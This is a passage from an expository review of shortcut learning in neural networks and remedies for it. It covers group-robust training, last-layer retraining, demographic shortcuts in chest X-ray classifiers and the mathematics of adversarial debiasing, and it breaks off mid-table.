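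Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by giving it larger values in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

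When both features were 90% reliable, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favored it even though it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it.

The same thing happened with simple images in which the colour of a circle was the shortcut and the colour of a square was the core feature. When the circle was large enough, ResNet-18 relied more on its colour than on the square's, even though the square's colour was more reliable. The background of a photograph usually fills more of the image than the object in front of it, which may be partly why image models rely on backgrounds.

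Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inherent in deep nonlinear networks. However, later work shows that a network's design affects which feature it relies on. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. A network with ReLU relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

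Teney and colleagues then used a computer search to find two new activation functions, one that favoured the digit and one that favoured the photograph. Each shifted the network's preference as intended, so simplicity bias does not follow from gradient descent alone. The remedy was only partial, because with enough training the networks went back to relying on the digit. The search also needed validation images in which only one part predicted the label, so someone had to know the shortcut. The networks were small and fully connected, far simpler than the image and language models in common use.

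### Larger models can memorise the exceptions

An obvious way to improve a model's accuracy on a rare group is to give that group's examples more weight in the loss. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this can stop working as the model grows. They weighted the loss so that all four CelebA groups counted equally, then trained versions of one network that differed only in width.

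The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average error improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%. Without the extra weighting, worst-group error was high at every width.

A small network cannot memorise many exceptions, so when training gives the rare groups heavy weight, it has to find a rule that works for them too. A large network can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the rest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising, and that this is the shortcut when the majority is large and the shortcut is a clearer signal than the core feature. In simulations that supported this explanation, larger models did worse on the rare groups when 90% of the artificial examples followed the shortcut, but better when the groups were the same size or the shortcut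 was replaced with noise.

Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. If a developer cuts every group to the size of the smallest, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and a model that uses it has to memorise as much as one that ignores it. On Waterbirds this leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 of 4,795. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on less than 5% of the data could perform about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Even the large models were small by 2026 standards, and the experiments do not show that today's largest models rely more on shortcuts than smaller ones do.

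### Giving rare groups more weight

Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024) point out in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* that no method can avoid shortcuts without assuming something about the data. Developers can supply group labels, which record the spurious feature for each example, or assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task.

Group-robust training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, uses group labels for every training example. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

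minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum covers only that group. The model does not need group labels after training.

This did not work well by itself in the study by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. A large network can fit every training example, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves little loss to reduce in the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either kind of training.

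The method worked once a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives the results for Waterbirds.

| Setting | Ordinary training: worst group | Group-robust training: worst group | Group-robust training: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
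| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse for the rarest group, which had 56 of the 4,795 images. A network that cannot fit every image must make some errors, and the average loss is lowest when those errors fall on the smallest group.

Labelling every example can be expensive. To train a detector of toxic comments this way, for instance, someone would have to record which social groups each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no group labels for the training data. A developer first trains an ordinary model for a short time and lists the training examples it gets wrong. The developer then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated many times.

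If the first model has learned exactly the 95% shortcut, it misclassifies only the 50 mismatched photographs. Including each one 19 times gives 950 matched and 950 mismatched examples, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Across two image datasets and two text datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary and group-robust training. Liu and colleagues found that they still needed group labels on a small validation set to choose the settings.

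The length of the first model's training also matters. If it stops before the model has learned the shortcut, the model's errors have little to do with the rare groups. If it goes on too long, the model may memorise the training data and make no errors. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this first stage should last at least as long as their Phase I.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group-robust training and Just Train Twice both train a whole network to perform well on rare groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that retraining only the last layer is often sufficient. The early layers of a classifier turn an image or text into a representation, and the last layer combines the numbers in that representation into a score for each label. In their method, called deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko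 and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one on a small dataset with equal-sized groups.

Suppose the last layer computes a score of 3 × background + 1 × bird, where +1 stands for water or a waterbird and −1 for land or a landbird. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The representation included the correct bird feature, but the last layer gave it too little weight. In balanced data the background doesn't help predict the bird, so a new last layer fitted to that data gives the background a weight near zero, and the same photograph gets a positive score. Real networks can behave much like this. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.

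They compared the methods on four benchmarks. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", which a model can use as a shortcut. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic comments, and mentions of certain social groups are correlated with toxicity. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

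| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group-robust training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
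| Group labels needed | None | Validation data | Training and validation data | Validation data |

With far fewer group labels, last-layer retraining roughly matched group-robust training on three of the benchmarks and fell three points short on MultiNLI. However, it fit the new layer on the validation data, whereas Just Train Twice used those data only to choose settings. All three methods reduced average accuracy, as expected when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

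The success of last-layer retraining also suggests that ordinary training teaches a network to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. For a network trained with no mismatched birds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the other two had learned to recognise birds almost as well, even though they relied on the background when there was one.

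These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new classifier fitted to the representation could still recover the harder feature when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new classifier could recover the feature for cars and trucks too.

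Last-layer retraining therefore works only if the network has learned the core feature as well as the shortcut during ordinary training, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results suggest that this happens when the correlation is moderate. Separate neurons then learn the core feature and the shortcut, and a new last layer can give more weight to the core-feature neurons. If the correlation is extreme and training is limited, the network hardly learns the core feature, so retraining has little of it to reweight.

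### What a new last layer cannot remove

Retraining the last layer leaves the representation unchanged, so the shortcut is still in it. Adversarial debiasing can instead target the representation itself. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined whether the retrained model still uses the shortcut. They used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. They added patches to some malignant images to balance the retraining data.

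| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. Afterwards the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, not 21, and false alarms for healthy people increased. The patch still affected the model's accuracy, which was much higher in both classes when a patch was present.

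Heatmaps of individual neurons suggested a reason. Some neurons responded only to the patch, and retraining gave them a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only scale such a neuron's whole output, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion without also keeping the response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that these heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

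Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in image models that classify objects by texture more than by shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

### Text classifiers and newer models

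Most of these benchmark results date from 2019 to 2023 and come from networks that are small by today's standards. Scale has not eliminated shortcut learning, since the much larger language models in Jia and Wu's 2026 experiment also learned a shortcut. But the remedies have mostly been tested on older models, and success on Waterbirds does not show how well they would work on the largest current ones.

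In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested them on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers still use for comparison. They also automated the search for shortcuts. A newer language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. Statistical checks keep the patterns that predict a label. The language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

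This last step matters because a model may ignore a correlation in its training data. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the system found in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns, which combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second.

The patterns can also replace hand-made group labels. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build balanced data and retrained only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Both results are slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human labels. BERT's average accuracy fell by less than two points. Both retrained models still misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in their worst group.

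The method did not help on MultiNLI. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and RoBERTa was about as accurate as before. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the relevant patterns are spread across three label classes and that a new last layer cannot separate them. Training a second model on the surface patterns alone, and giving less weight to the examples it predicted confidently, worked best. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. HANS is a test set designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words.

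RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS without any such treatment, so its more extensive pretraining seems to have weakened the word-overlap shortcut. But its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments before retraining was 3.3 points lower than BERT's, so better pretraining had not removed the link between mentions of social groups and predictions of toxicity.

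## Race and sex as shortcuts when the model is not told them

A model can learn to use a person's race or sex as a shortcut even if neither is among its inputs. Deleting these protected attributes from the data is therefore a weak safeguard.

### Deleting the protected column

Deleting race and sex from the data fails because other inputs carry much of the same information. A surname is a clue to race, and so is a postcode where neighbourhoods are segregated. A first name, height or a long career break is a clue to sex. Each clue may be weak by itself, but a model can combine them. Suppose two groups are the same size and each feature independently points to the right group 70% of the time. A majority vote among three features is right 78% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is right 95% of the time. Real features carry overlapping information, so each extra one adds less than this, but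 many datasets have hundreds of features.

As in Isley and colleagues' admissions study, a model trained on biased scores reproduces the bias to the extent that its inputs reveal the group. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, but past assessors marked everyone in group B down by 20 points. If one neighbourhood is 80% B and an equally large one is 20% B, a model given only the neighbourhood learns to subtract 16 points (80% of 20) from everyone in the first and 4 from everyone in the second. Members of B then lose 13.6 points on average and members of A lose 6.4, so 7.2 points of the original gap remain. The model also penalises members of A in the first neighbourhood, whom the assessors had treated fairly. If neighbourhood indicated group correctly 95% of the time instead of 80%, about 16 points of the gap would remain.

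A medical image has no separate field for race or sex that developers could delete. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a model predicted demographic attributes from 480 chest X-rays more accurately than three experienced radiologists. Developers cannot simply crop out the racial signal because, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), it is spread across the image, and part of it comes from how the image was taken, such as the angle of view.

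### Which cue a network learns

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested whether networks prefer some cues when all of them predict the label equally well. In their training sets, several cues always varied together. For example, label 1 might always go with small red triangles and label 2 with large blue squares, so a network could get a perfect score using colour, size or shape alone. They then tested the network on images that separate the cues. If it labels a small blue triangle as 2, it is using colour.

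All three kinds of network that the researchers trained relied on colour far more than on the other cues. The researchers repeated the experiment on photographs of faces with recorded age, gender and ethnicity. All three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, and least on age, and this order held across ten runs with different starting weights. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the matched cues, the networks relied most on gender.

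Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to simplicity bias. For the coloured shapes, they estimated how large a network had to be to memorise the labels for each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks' preferences followed the same ranking. There is no such estimate for the faces, so the idea that ethnicity is an easy cue because skin colour is easy to detect is an analogy with the coloured shapes. The preference was also weaker for faces, and none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on faces like those in training, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled.

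### Gender leakage from balanced data

If a label appears with one gender more often than the other, a developer can discard examples until it no longer does. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that this achieved little. The study used images of people from the COCO collection, which has labels for objects, and the imSitu collection, which has labels for activities such as cooking.

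Their measure, leakage, is how often a second classifier can correctly guess the person's gender from the labels alone. Guessing at random gives 50%. Dataset leakage uses the true labels, and model leakage uses the model's outputs. Some leakage is unavoidable, because if plates appear more often in pictures of women, even a correct "plate" label is a clue to gender. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the model, and measured the leakage again. Bias amplification is how much the model's leakage exceeds this figure. In imSitu, for instance, women appear cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

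| Training data | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from the model | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the leakage from the true labels but left bias amplification about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were using features that the dataset does not label. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across all the pictures, the model will predict cooking too often for women. COCO labels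 only 80 kinds of object, so a developer cannot balance everything else in the scene.

When the researchers covered every person with a black box, the second classifier could still guess the person's gender from the model's outputs 64% of the time on COCO and 63% on imSitu, so the rest of the scene also carried information about gender. Adversarial debiasing, applied to a late layer of the network, reduced amplification further, to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu. It lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 1.2 and 2.3 points, while the black boxes lowered it by 12 and 17.

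The comparison between models and labels is somewhat uneven because the second classifier received the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no true labels. Scores can carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format.

### Fairness gaps at other hospitals

Medical imaging offers a harder test because errors can delay treatment and hospitals often use models developed elsewhere. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups.

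In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to find out whether demographic shortcuts were involved. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and six training methods, each with various settings. The researchers froze each network's representation and trained a probe to predict the attribute from it. They also measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease.

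The gaps reached 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

Several methods, including group-robust training and an adversarial method called DANN, closed these gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed disease well in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere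 were only weakly related.

A gap between groups can open even if a model gets worse for all of them. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. When it was tested on the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

For each training method, Yang and colleagues picked the network with the smallest gap in Boston and tested it in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. The networks trained with DANN had the smallest gaps on average. When the researchers instead chose from all the networks with adequate performance, picking the one that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

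This evidence is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. Values such as 10⁻¹¹⁷ are far too small for a comparison of 42 settings, so the test seems to have counted the 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations. The results for race also depend on a single additional hospital, because only one of the five outside collections recorded race.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

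A model can encode an attribute without using it as a shortcut. If a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women, even a perfect diagnosis gives some information about a patient's sex. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing "man" for every ill patient and "woman" for every healthy one would be right 60% of the time. Sex can also be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, as with breast cancer. In such cases, Yang and colleagues say, a model's reliance on sex should match the true causal effect of sex.

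Even perfect probe accuracy does not prove that the model uses the attribute. Glocker and colleagues explain that a probe learns its own weights, which may differ from those the model uses for its diagnosis. Suppose a model represents each patient as two numbers, which it adds to get a disease score, and the first number is always larger than the second for men and smaller for women. A man with 3 and 1 and a woman with 1 and 3 both get a disease score of 4. A probe can identify their sex by subtracting the second number from the first, but that difference has no effect on the diagnosis.

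Comparing a disease detector with an untrained or unrelated network can help show whether the detector learned race as a shortcut. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes earlier research in which networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. The photograph network was not trained on diagnoses, so it could not have learned race as a shortcut to them. The similarity suggests that the disease detectors learned little or no racial shortcut either.

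### Shortcut testing

A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added a second output to a diagnostic network to predict the patient's age, and varied how its errors affected the shared representation, so that training pushed the network either to encode age more strongly or to remove it. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were also less fair. They defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, which allows for age's real effect on the risk of many diseases.

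They checked the method on chest X-rays by changing the link between age and fluid around the lungs in the training data. When patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without, the correlation between how strongly the model encoded age and how unfair it was reached 0.67. The correlation was 0.22 in the original data, where the age gap was three years, and not significant when the ages matched.

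The same experiment showed that how well a network encodes age is, alone, a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the biased data. This need not contradict the correlations that Yang and colleagues found, because Yang's group compared networks trained on the same data for the same task.

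Shortcut testing also found that a network for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Some versions of it were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In a skin-disease model, by contrast, performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing how the model encoded age had no clear effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or too few examples of it.

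That negative result is not decisive, because the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present and does not measure how much harm it does.

### Chest X-ray studies from 2026

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared how well a model's representations encode each of 24 patient attributes with how much a classifier uses that attribute. They took representations from six existing image models, removed the part that a linear model could predict from an attribute, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.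 Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Attribute | How well a probe could read it (AUROC) | Average loss in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attributes that mattered most were the ones most strongly associated with the findings on the X-ray, not the easiest to read. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so a small drop in performance shows only that the attribute wasn't necessary for diagnosis. The original classifier may still have used it. They also removed the attributes only linearly, and a nonlinear probe could still read sex and race well.

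Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed sex, race and age together and looked at fairness instead of accuracy. They used concept erasure, which here altered a finished representation so that a linear model could no longer read those attributes from it. Before erasure, classifiers built on one image model wrongly cleared ill patients under 40 more often than ill patients in the largest age group, with a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With a second image model, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 with the first model and 0.01 with the second.

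These results suggest that the classifiers had been using age in a way that harmed younger patients. The evidence on race was inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first model, but the uncertainty range for that drop included zero, and the gap barely changed with the second model. Erasure also made matters worse for patients aged 80 and over, who went from having fewer missed diagnoses than the largest age group to having more with the first model.

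Some racial gaps may come from the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine image models, each with a single cut-off for all patients. At the Boston hospital, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of them. The typical difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At Stanford, 54 classifiers showed a significant difference, typically of 6 per 100. But no classifier at either hospital showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, which measures ranking and does not depend on the cut-off.

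This pattern can arise when a classifier ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. More of that group's patients then score above the cut-off, whether or not they are ill. Among Boston patients under 40, for example, the classifiers typically raised a false alarm for 28% of X-rays from White patients and 13% of those from Hispanic patients. They also detected 70% of the real cases among White patients, compared with 50% among Hispanic patients.

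The racial groups were too small for the absence of significant differences in AUROC to prove that the rankings were equally good. In Boston, a difference of less than about 0.08 would usually have gone undetected. Small groups also affect the 0.069 racial gap in AUROC that Kim and colleagues report from the same hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues found a typical gap of 0.060 there and calculated that chance alone would produce about 0.046.

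Changing the image model's training made little difference. The typical gap in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals, was 9 per 100 for image models trained on the hospital's usual mix of patients and 10 per 100 for those trained on racially balanced data. It was also 9 per 100 for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about race or disease. These results suggest that retraining the image model may not close the gap. They do not rule out a shortcut, because the classifier on top could still have picked up racial information from the random network's output. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group first. But a hospital that set separate cut-offs by race would have to record each patient's race and use it in the decision.

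## How adversarial debiasing works

So many inputs carry information about race and sex that developers cannot find and remove all of it. Adversarial debiasing uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. The adversary learns to detect this information in what the predictor produces, and the predictor learns to do its task without passing on any that the adversary can use.

### From domain adaptation to fairness

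The method comes from domain adaptation, where developers have labelled data from one setting and need a model that works in another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained a network on plain handwritten digits, and it correctly classified 57% of digits blended into colour photographs. They then added a second classifier to predict from the network's representation whether an image was plain or blended, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. Accuracy on the blended digits rose to 81%, although the network never received labels for them. A network trained on labelled blended digits reached 99%.

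In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues based the method on an earlier theorem. Leaving aside sampling error, a classifier's error in the new setting is at most the sum of three quantities: its error in the old setting, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two settings apart, and the lowest total error that any single rule can reach across both. Adversarial training reduces the second quantity but cannot reduce the third, which is large when the two settings need different rules. Ganin and colleagues called their network DANN, and Yang and colleagues later used the same method on chest X-rays.

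Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness by treating two groups of people, such as men and women, as the two settings. If no classifier can tell men from women using the representation, then any classifier built on it must select men and women at the same rate, which is called demographic parity. A network could achieve this by giving everyone the same representation, but that would be useless, so Edwards and Storkey also trained theirs to predict the label and, in some versions, to reconstruct the original input.

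Three later papers developed the method. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that the adversary's training examples determine which fairness criterion the predictor moves towards. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proved limits on how unfair a classifier built on the representation can be. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) attached the adversary to the predictor's output instead of its representation. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, the fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a version of Zhang and colleagues' method for yes-or-no predictions from tables of data.

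### The minimax objective

Let W stand for the predictor's weights and U for the adversary's. L_P is the predictor's loss on its task. L_A is the adversary's loss in predicting the protected attribute, so it is high when the adversary predicts badly. Both models train on one objective:

minimise over W, maximise over U: L_P(W) − α L_A(W, U)

The adversary affects only the second term, which has a minus sign, so it maximises the objective by minimising its own loss. The predictor can lower the objective either by improving at its task or by raising the adversary's loss. The number α sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss. If α is 2, a one-unit rise in the adversary's loss offsets a two-unit rise in the task loss. If α is 0, the predictor trains in the ordinary way.

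Mathematicians call this a minimax problem. Its solution is a saddle point, where neither model can do better by changing its own weights alone.

Ganin and Lempitsky found a simple way to train both models at once. Training relies on gradients, which measure how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. The training algorithm computes the gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky inserted a "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the adversary. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back.

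The adversary's weights come after the reversal layer, so they receive the normal gradient and the adversary improves. The weights that compute the representation come before it, so they receive the reversed gradient and change in the direction that makes the adversary worse. They also receive the normal gradient from the task. The final layers that turn the representation into a prediction receive only the task gradient.

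Edwards and Storkey, and later Madras and colleagues, instead alternated between updating the predictor with the adversary held fixed and updating the adversary with the predictor held fixed. Ideally, the adversary would train to perfection before each predictor update, since only the best possible adversary measures how much information remains. Edwards and Storkey considered that unrealistic and described alternation as a heuristic that might not converge.

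### Attaching the adversary to the representation or the output

Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who supplies representations to other companies without knowing what those companies will predict or whether they care about fairness. For demographic parity, they score the adversary by adding the share of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1.

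The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. If the lender in the earlier example, who approved 50% of Group 1 and 32% of Group 2, had based its decisions on the representation, an adversary could copy them, guessing "Group 1" for everyone approved and "Group 2" for everyone rejected. It would be right about 50% of Group 1 and 68% of Group 2, for a score of 0.18, which equals the gap between the approval rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as well as the copying one, so the gap can't exceed its score. If the best adversary scores 0.05, no lender using that representation can have a gap above five percentage points. Madras and colleagues prove a similar limit for equalized odds when the adversary also receives the true label.

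The limit holds only for the best possible adversary. An adversary that does badly in training may just be weak, so researchers often train new probes afterwards to check.

An adversary attached to the output of a yes-or-no classifier receives less information than one attached to the representation. Madras and colleagues point out that using an optimal adversary of this kind is equivalent to adding the fairness gap to the loss as a penalty. The representation can still contain the protected attribute, and someone who replaces the final layer could use it.

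They tested the difference on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained networks to produce representations, froze them, and then trained ordinary classifiers on them to predict claims for ten medical conditions. They measured unfairness as the gap between the two age groups' false positive rates plus the gap between their false negative rates. For seven of the ten conditions, unfairness was lower with an adversary on the representation than with any of the four alternatives. For one condition, unfairness was 0.28 for a classifier trained on the raw data, 0.34 with an adversary on the output and 0.19 with an adversary on the representation.

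When only one prediction matters, an output adversary can be very small, because its input is a single score, and it also works with a predictor that has no hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

### The update rule, term by term

Gradient reversal adds the task gradient and the reversed adversary gradient. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the sum can still point in a direction that helps the adversary, and they added a term to prevent this. At each step, the predictor's weights move against the following direction:

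∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Here ∇L_P and ∇L_A are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the predictor's weights.

- **The task gradient, ∇L_P,** is the one used in ordinary training. Moving against it improves the predictions.
- **The projection** is the part of the task gradient that runs along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it leaves only changes that, for a small enough step, do not affect the adversary's loss.
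- **The last term, −α∇L_A,** raises the adversary's loss. Without it, the predictor would never act against the adversary, and random variation between batches of data would probably end up helping the adversary.

For example, a predictor might have two weights, with a task gradient of (4, 3), an adversary's gradient of (2, 0) and α equal to 1. Lowering the first weight would reduce both the task loss and the adversary's loss, while the second weight affects only the task loss. The projection of (4, 3) onto (2, 0) is (4, 0). The table shows how the weights and losses change under different rules, per unit of step size and for very small steps.

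| Rule | Change in weights | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
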